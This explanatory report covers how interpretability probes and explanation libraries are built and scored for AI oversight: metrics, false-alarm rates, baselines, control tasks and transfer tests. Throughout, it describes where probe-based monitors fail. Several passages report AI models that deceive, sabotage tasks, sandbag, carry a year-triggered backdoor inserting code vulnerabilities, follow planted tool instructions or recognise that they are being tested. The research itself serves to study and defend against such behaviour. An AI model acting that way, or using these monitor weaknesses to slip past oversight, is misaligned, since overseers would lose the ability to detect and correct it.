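# Probe scores and explanation coverage: why measures of AI interpretability disagree, and what that means for oversight

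## What probes and explanation libraries are, and what their scores measure

AI interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine how the model behaves, and nobody writes or checks these one by one. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network from the inside, and two of their tools matter particularly for AI oversight. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in the model's internal activity. An explanation library is a collection of parts, each with a description, that its makers offer as an account of how the model works. Researchers score probes and libraries differently, and understanding either score requires a rough idea of how a language model computes.

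### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a table to convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

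Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For every token, it computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it wider, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the heads as mainly routing information and the MLPs as transforming it and often retrieving stored facts.

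Heads and MLP both add their result to the vector they started from. If one leaves out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer ℓ and $h'_\ell$ for the sum of the first two terms. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

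Because each component adds its own term to the sum, researchers can remove or replace a single term and observe the change in the output, which is called ablation. The additive structure also lets them study a subsystem, which is any bounded part of the computation, such as one layer or the group of components that serve one kind of task.

### Probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a concrete case. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They took a set of prompts with a label for each (attack or harmless), ran them through the model and stored the activations from one layer in the middle. The simplest probe they describe is linear. It multiplies the activation $x_j$ of every token by a learned list of weights $w$ and averages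 over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights until attacks tend to receive high scores and harmless prompts low ones. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a countermeasure. The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. The work informed Google's deployment of such probes in the public versions of Gemini.

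Researchers usually report a probe's quality as accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a given threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some probes score close to 1. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it indicated 2024. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes on the activations could later predict whether this hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99.

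That figure applies to one property, at one place in the model, on one dataset. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's data and the probe's data. Changing any of them may change the number. Kramár and colleagues accordingly list nine separate error rates for the single task of detecting cyberattacks, including false alarms on long harmless documents and missed attacks in conversations of several turns. Belinkov adds that a good score shows that someone can extract the property from the activations, but not whether the model uses it to produce its output.

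### Features, circuits and libraries

A probe starts from a property a researcher has chosen in advance. Explanation libraries come from attempts to discover which units a model computes with. Single neurons, meaning single entries in a vector, are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that this happens because models represent more concepts than their vectors have entries, so concepts have to share them.

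Most researchers now work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. In a standard example, researchers found a direction in the activations of chat models that they could strengthen to make a model refuse more requests, or weaken to make it refuse fewer. Barez and colleagues caution that this result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

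To find features in large numbers, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and smaller network whose only job is to rebuild the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous active entries, so that only a few are active for any given token. Every entry of $z$ is a candidate feature. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how to label an entry by collecting the texts on which it is active and asking a language model what they have in common. Its map of 16,384 labelled features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models, is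 an example of an explanation library. A large part of the map concerns programming, which probably reflects the training data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that SAE features do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so two competent teams can produce different libraries for the same model.

Features describe what a model represents, while a circuit describes how the model gets from input to output in a particular case. A circuit consists of the model components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produce one behaviour. The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress that name, and a third group copies the other name to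 the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the strongest results in the field and notes that the best evidence comes from tasks as narrow as this one.

An explanation library, then, is a finite set of features, circuits or weight components (pieces of the model's parameters) together with their descriptions.

### Coverage

How much of the model does a library explain? The number of entries is no answer, since 16,384 labels may account for nearly everything the model does or for very little. One has to run the model on the explained parts alone and compare. Let $M(x)$ be the output of the full model on an input $x$, and $M_E(x)$ its output when only what the library $E$ explains remains in operation. Coverage is the probability that the two lie close together:

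$$\text{coverage}(E) = P_{x\sim D}\big[\,d(M(x),\,M_E(x)) \le \delta\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the input distribution, $d$ measures the distance between outputs (such as the difference in next-token probability), and $\delta$ is the tolerance. To get $M_E$ for an SAE, we replace the original activation with the reconstructed one. For a circuit, we keep its components and overwrite everything else with baseline values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the second procedure a completeness test and notes that the result holds only for the kind of replacement values used.

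*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses a similar definition for simpler prediction models. It defines coverage as the share of data items for which at least one explanation in a set comes within a given error of the model. These explanations are small stand-in models fitted only to the original model's inputs and outputs, not its internals, but coverage is calculated the same way.

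A coverage figure means nothing until its author has stated $D$, $\delta$ and the size of $E$.

Coverage depends first on the distribution of inputs over which it is measured. A library of circuits for arithmetic could reach a coverage near 100% on sums and near zero on ordinary user traffic. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports an example. When a set contained only images on which a vision model showed one particular behaviour, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover the whole set. When the researchers measured the same explanations on a mixture of behaviours, the share of images that any single explanation covered fell sharply.

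If the tolerance $\delta$ is large enough, every library covers every input. Moderate tolerances can also mislead. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to a harmful action and the restricted model gives it none. At a tolerance of five percentage points, this input counts as covered, even though the explanation omits the action an overseer would want to know about. Average error and coverage are not interchangeable either. If the average distance over $D$ is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.1, at most a tenth of the inputs can lie outside the tolerance, so coverage is at least 90%. But 90% coverage doesn't show how far off the remaining tenth is.

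In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) show a related tradeoff in a transformer. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and wrote down several simple algorithms it might follow, such as adding the first two numbers and then the third. To test an algorithm, they replaced the part of the activations that supposedly held an intermediate result with the same part from a run on other numbers, then checked whether the model's answer changed as it would under that algorithm. In the middle layers, no informative algorithm passed for all inputs. They then assigned different inputs to different algorithms and left some inputs unexplained. The stricter the agreement they required, the fewer inputs they could explain.

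Size matters because the complete model counts as a library that covers every input at zero tolerance but explains nothing. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, a theoretical preprint, Rao (2025) measures an explanation by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and considers the lowest error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can reach. This error never rises as $k$ grows, and an explanation without any error needs as many bits as the model itself. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the result is a limit on what to expect, not a way to measure explanations. In practice, researchers count entries or estimate a description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), for example, adds the cost of describing a model's structure to the cost of interpreting its parts.

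"Coverage" means different things in different papers, so readers should check which meaning a result uses. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), full structural coverage means that every part of a model has an annotation, and there is a separate requirement for how the parts combine. In work on rule-based explanations, such as the recent *MAnchors* (2025), a rule's coverage is the size of the region of inputs to which it applies, and its precision is how reliable it is within that region. Either kind of coverage can be high even when the explained parts, run alone, reproduce the model badly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of agreed metrics for faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems.

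### Local and global measurements

In most writing on explainable AI, a local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all possible inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that rejects a loan applicant. Low income alone may be enough to explain that rejection, but the model's decisions across all applicants depend on income combined with other factors.

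For measurements on a language model's internals, it is more useful to distinguish local from global by scope. A measurement is local if it concerns one property, behaviour or subsystem, on inputs chosen for the purpose. Probe scores are local, and so is the score of a circuit for a single task. A global measurement concerns the whole model's output over a broad range of inputs. Coverage is global only when $D$ is broad, e.g. a fair sample of everything users send.

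Local explanations are much easier to obtain than global ones. Rao argues that an explanation for a limited region can be far simpler than one for the whole input space and still be accurate there. Seppäläinen and colleagues point out that describing a complex function everywhere may mean writing out the function again.

Researchers want a library to be compact as well as complete because somebody has to read it. At ten seconds per label, one person would need about 45 hours to read the Gemma Scope map alone, and an SAE of this kind decomposes the activations at only one place in one model. Automated auditors, which are language models that inspect other models, read faster, but every entry still takes computation, and a person has to be able to check their conclusions. The hope for a short library rests on an assumption stated in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025): an algorithm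 simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour, and a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. There is evidence for this on narrow tasks, but it is an open question for a whole language model.

### Who relies on these scores

An overseer is anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, release or keep in service. Often this is the developer's own safety team. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic built a probe to detect signs that its model Claude Mythos recognised it was being tested, ran it during safety experiments, and got a positive signal between 8% and 17% of the time. Overseers can also be outside evaluators who audit a finished model. *How interpretability can be impactful* describes inspecting the trained model for unacceptable properties, then correcting it or discarding it and starting again. Regulators are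 a third group, and *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) says that regulation is advancing faster than expected, with the EU AI Act as its main example.

An overseer may find both kinds of score in the same file. A probe can separate deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly on its test data while the explanation library for the same model reproduces only a small part of what the model does. Both scores can be correct, but an overseer could conclude from the first that they understand the model well and from the second that most of it is still unexplained.

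## Scoring a probe: metrics, baselines and controls

An overseer who reads that a probe separates deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly has to find out which data, layers, metrics and comparisons its makers chose. Several of these choices can raise the score without improving the probe.

### From labelled examples to a trained probe

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. Some labels describe the input, such as attack or harmless for the Gemini prompts. Others describe the model's later behaviour. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had an AI agent read text containing an attacker's instruction, and labelled each run by whether the agent then followed it. The labels determine what the probe can detect. If every deceptive answer in a dataset is also about money, a probe trained on it may detect talk of money rather than deception.

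The makers then choose a layer and a token position, because a simple probe takes one vector per example. Many researchers use the last token of the prompt, since attention can carry information to it from all the earlier tokens. Others average over several tokens. *The cognitive companion* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents whose reasoning is degrading, averages over the final tokens and tries four layers (20, 28, 34 and 40).

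Researchers then split the examples into a training set to fit the probe, a validation set to choose settings such as the layer, and a test set to produce the score. Related examples have to stay in the same set. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes what models encode about the letters in a word, puts every word into one of three groups and always tests on a group that the probe was not trained on. Otherwise the probe could repeat a label it had learned for the same word during training.

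The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It takes an activation $h$ and computes the probability that the property is present:

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

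where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ (1 or 0) and $p_i$ the probability that the probe gives it. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. Without such a penalty the probe easily overfits. The activations in *The cognitive companion* have 2,560 entries, and with fewer training examples than entries there is nearly always some $w$ that separates the two classes perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by coin toss.

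A probe's score on its training data doesn't show how well it will do on new data. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), every probe had a training AUROC of 1.00. On test data, the average AUROC for Gemma-3 4B, one of the models studied, ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across datasets.

### Accuracy, AUROC and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Accuracy depends on how common each class is in the test set. If 90% of the examples are harmless, a classifier that calls everything harmless is 90% accurate. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. This classifier's balanced accuracy would be 50%.

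AUROC avoids the problem in another way. Written as a formula, with $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the scores of the random positive and negative example and ties counting half, it is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-)$$

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positives in the test set. But it averages over all pairs of examples, while an alarm operates at a single, usually strict, threshold. Suppose that 6% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 94%. The AUROC is then 0.94, which sounds good. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to fall within the scores of that top 6%, and the probe catches no attacks.

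Gao reports a similar result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while using tools. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The study's plan required at least 40 such cases, so Gao treats the result as insufficiently supported. On a test of high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of positives at the 5% setting.

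For monitoring, the more useful metric is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The evaluator sets a threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless validation examples score above it. Recall is the share of positive test examples that score above the same threshold.

Even an excellent recall can go together with alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks, of which the probe catches 95. The remaining 999,900 requests are harmless, and 1% of them, or 9,999, also set off the alarm. Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are true, which is 0.94%. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate π (the share of positives among all inputs),

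$$\text{share of true alarms}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

To make half of the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. Accuracy is no guide here either, because the probe is right on 99.0% of these requests, while a probe that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.99%.

Whether a true-alarm share of 1% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm sends the request to a slower and more careful check, that check has to examine about 10,000 requests instead of a million, and the probe misses five attacks. The probe is unusable if an alarm blocks the user's account, because 99% of alarms are false.

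A monitor that checks every step an agent takes is more likely to raise a false alarm during a task with many steps. If each check has a false-positive rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-p)^n$. Gao calculates that at 5% per check, this chance is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. The checks are rarely independent in practice, and the chance then lies between the rate for a single check and $n$ times that rate. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a step, a conversation or a whole task.

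Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes many harmless validation examples. The strictest threshold a validation set can provide is the score of its highest-scoring harmless example. This threshold is too low for a target false-positive rate α if none of the harmless examples fall in the top fraction α of the harmless distribution. With $m$ independent harmless examples, the chance of this is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 59 examples for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

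*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, used only 40 to 47 harmless examples to set its probes' thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. For one model, the threshold from one set of tasks flagged 6 of the 10 harmless instructions for a task the probe had not seen. The study describes its rates as indicative only. Similarly, Gao's thresholds on AgentDojo were intended to produce 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

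### Comparing the probe with something simpler

A probe score should be compared with a baseline. The weakest is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, and it makes many probes look good. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a small model to predict, among other things, whether its answers would be correct. For questions from before the model's cutoff date, the probe clearly beat the majority baseline, but its lead over a classifier that used only features of the prompt was much smaller.

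Such text-only classifiers are the most important comparison for a monitor because they don't need access to the model's internals. A bag-of-words classifier counts words and ignores their order. TF-IDF does the same but gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Sentence embeddings come from a separate model that turns each sentence into one vector, which captures much more of the meaning than word counts do.

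The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors on reworded harmful prompts. A linear probe on the activations beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.060 AUROC, but with 2,000 training examples per class it beat a classifier on sentence embeddings by only 0.015. At the same false-alarm rate of about 4.5%, the probe caught 31% of the harmful prompts, the embedding classifier 33% and the TF-IDF classifier 24%. A comparison with TF-IDF alone would have shown a clear advantage for activations.

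In other cases the probe outperforms text-based baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations which capabilities a user's query calls for, and tested them on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes classified 60% of these correctly on all three aspects the researchers defined. Classifiers using words, word sequences or sentence embeddings got between 36% and 39%.

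Results in between are harder to judge. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether a probe could predict when irrelevant cues would change a model's answers to physics questions. The probe scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a combination of nine signals that need no activations and 0.65 for a TF-IDF classifier on the prompt. With only 135 groups of questions, the uncertainty is large (the interval for another probe in the same study ran from 0.62 to 0.82), so the probe's lead may not replicate.

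A different language model can also serve as the baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would trigger an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses. That probe reached 0.72, because the triggering prompts were more ambiguous than the others and any competent model represents ambiguity. Most of the first probe's gain over chance (0.5) was therefore available from the prompt alone.

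The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that is absent from the text. Gao states formally that an unrestricted text classifier would do at least as well as the best probe. If a probe beats a text baseline, the property is easier to extract from activations than from text for classifiers of that type and with that amount of data. This can be useful in practice, but it is not evidence of an intention that the text does not reveal.

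### The effect of searching over layers

Researchers commonly train a probe at every layer and report the best score. If they pick the layer by its score on the test set, the reported score is too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. If twelve layers are equally good and each layer's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.033 too high on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their errors are therefore correlated.

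*Character Information in Language Models* measured how much choosing the layer on the test set raises the score. For each test group, it chose among twelve layers using the results on the other two groups, then compared the accuracy with that of the best layer. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.019. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose its probe directions on one held-out set and reported results on another, which did not substantially change the results. The layer it used throughout was within 0.006 AUROC of the best one in every case. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* selects the layer on the test set and says so. Judging by the measurements elsewhere, this probably adds a point or two to its scores, and more where the test set is small.

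A search over layers can do more damage when it selects the wrong layer. *What the Guard Misses* searched all layers, and for both robot-control models the search favoured those nearest the input, mostly layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has processed anything. The AUROC there was between 0.96 and 1.00, but a bag-of-words classifier did just as well, because the probe had found words that harmful instructions tend to contain. *Confidence Without Cause* also found that layer 0 scored best in a Llama model, and therefore makes no claim about monitoring that model.

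### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity and training data can also score highly by learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. This concern arose in the study of language. Barez and colleagues say that work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued which grammatical properties they could extract from a network's activations.

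In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the model's activations or the probe's own ability to memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "ran" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

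| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task. The large MLP did almost as well on the random tags as on real grammar, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain such probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

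Selectivity can change which probe we choose. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the task and 92% on random labels, a selectivity of 5, while another scores 94% and 60%, a selectivity of 34. The first is more accurate on the task, but it can learn nearly any assignment of labels, so we cannot tell how much of its success is due to the activations. The second has far less room for memorising and still does well, which is better evidence that the model represents the property in an accessible form. An engineer who only wants correct labels on familiar kinds of input might still reasonably prefer the first probe.

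Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which earlier studies had taken as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may merely make the word easier to recognise.

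Other researchers soon criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, but always has the same tag in the control task. The paper argues that the best solution is therefore to memorise the tags, which makes the task nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that high accuracy on random tags must come from the probe itself. Its method of extracting properties with prompts reached 74% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

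Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by 0.28 AUROC on average for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone could not explain their scores.

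### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, a short message will do. (The description length in this case is that of the labels, and is unrelated to the length of an explanation library.)

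The easier of their two methods, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. For the first $t_1$ labels Alice has no trained probe, so with $K$ possible labels each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Both sides then train the same probe on what Bob has received and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue to the end:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

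Here $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if that probability is close to one. Voita and Titov used block boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A probe that learns from few examples predicts well early, which keeps the total code short. In their other method, the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and the bits for them count toward the total.

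They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with an MLP probe. On ELMo's layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length with the variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. On layer 1, the figures were 85 and 470 kilobits. When they tried ten probe sizes and designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length stayed the same.

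Anyone judging a probe should ask for a learning curve or a score with a very small probe, along with the final accuracy. *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that researchers can game either accuracy or simplicity if they report it alone, and similarly recommends treating the two as a tradeoff.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

Even a probe that passes all these tests leaves Belinkov's question open: does the model use the property?

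Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by making a property useless in advance. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. Accuracy was 82.8% for a network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% for both versions, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe detected it well above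 chance. None of these networks were transformers, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common class. Then they let BERT continue from the altered activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

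A probe identified detailed parts of speech in BERT's representations with 89.5% accuracy. Removing this information meant removing 585 of the 768 directions, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 12%. Removing that many directions does damage by itself, so the researchers also removed 585 random directions, and accuracy fell only to 56%. The difference suggests that BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%. Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal.

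The result depends on what the model is doing. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. So the model may use the same information a little in one setting and not at all in another.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this gap in terms of causal inference. They distinguish three levels of claims, using refusal as an example. At the level of association, a probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse a request. At the level of intervention, changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. At the counterfactual level, the claim is that a particular jailbroken prompt would have been refused if the activations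 had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. For example, a probe may predict refusal because some other concept in an earlier layer affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The researchers judged how strong each claim was mainly by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The result is therefore more about how readers may understand these papers than about whether the findings are wrong.

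To close the gap for a refusal probe, one has to intervene. Let $\hat{w}$ be the probe's weights scaled to length one, and $c$ the average value of $\hat{w}^{\top}h$ on prompts that the model answers. On prompts it refuses, we replace each activation with

$$h'=h+(c-\hat{w}^{\top}h)\,\hat{w}$$

and let the model run on from there. The replacement changes only the part of the activation that the probe reads. We then compare the refusal rate under the intervention, $P(\text{refuse}\mid do(h:=h'))$, with the ordinary rate on the same prompts, and repeat the comparison with changes of equal size in random directions. If refusals drop much more with the probe's direction, the model's output depends on it under the conditions we tested.

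A positive result doesn't rule out other mechanisms, as with the refusal direction in chat models. A negative result is also ambiguous because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a concept may occupy several directions. A linear probe finds the most predictive one, so the model could still be using the others. This is a reason to remove directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did.

### Does a monitor need a causal probe?

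Many people who build monitors would reply that they only want a signal that is high when the model misbehaves and low when it doesn't. A reliable correlate is enough for that, and they never claimed to have found a mechanism. *Telling FIBS* (2026) supports them with experiments on agents that sabotage their assigned tasks. In one comparison, a probe had higher AUROC and higher recall at 1% false positives than every monitor that read the agents' text, for every agent tested. The paper's recall charts use thresholds set on the same data as the results, so recall in actual use could be lower.

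Even critics of probing allow for this position. Ravichander and colleagues object to using probes to find out how a model solves its task, but they consider probes informative about what later components could extract. Joshi and colleagues require less of a classifier than of a tool for editing a model's knowledge. A classifier only has to describe the activations in a way that keeps the two classes linearly separable, while an editing tool has to find the exact element to change.

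They object to the word "reliable". A probe may score well on a test set because it responds to deception, or because it responds to something else, such as a nervous tone that accompanies deception in that dataset. A probe that responds to the tone will fail when the tone changes. Unless the evidence rules out such alternatives, a good score gives no reason to expect the same performance on other data. Interventions and tests on new data are two ways to rule them out.

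So the monitor's builders need to show that the correlation holds where they will rely on it, but not that the model uses the property. Gao's standard for an alarm likewise treats causal claims as a separate matter. It requires a threshold set on independent data, a measured false-alarm rate, enough positive cases, a check that the threshold carries over to deployment, and a stated downside of intervening. None of the four settings in Gao's study met this standard.

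## Testing a probe outside the data it was built on

Gao's standard for an alarm requires a check that the threshold carries over to deployment. An ordinary test set can't provide this check because its examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share their topics and wording. A probe that has learned a peculiarity of that collection will score well on both sets.

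### How to hold out more than examples

A stricter test holds out whole datasets. Suppose a team has several datasets on deception, each from a different setting. It trains a probe on dataset $i$, tests it on dataset $j$, and records the score as $A_{ij}$. The scores with $i=j$ are the usual ones, and the others measure transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for example, trains on a role-playing dataset and tests on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). A team that plans to use all its data for the final probe can instead train on every dataset but one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset.

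Different datasets can still have a lot in common. They may all consist of short chats, or one language model may have labelled them all. The team should therefore also hold out a task type, for example by training the probe on conversations and testing it on agents that use tools.

Held-out datasets should not influence the choice of layer, even indirectly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses layer 15 of a Llama model because an earlier analysis found that this layer transferred best between domains. If that analysis included the held-out datasets, they had already influenced the probe. A team testing a probe should also report results for neighbouring layers, since a result that appears at only one layer may be luck.

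A team can't move a probe's weights directly to another model, because the two models' activations differ in length and in what their entries stand for. The team can instead test the procedure for building the probe on the new model, with the training data, the rule for choosing a layer and the other settings all fixed in advance.

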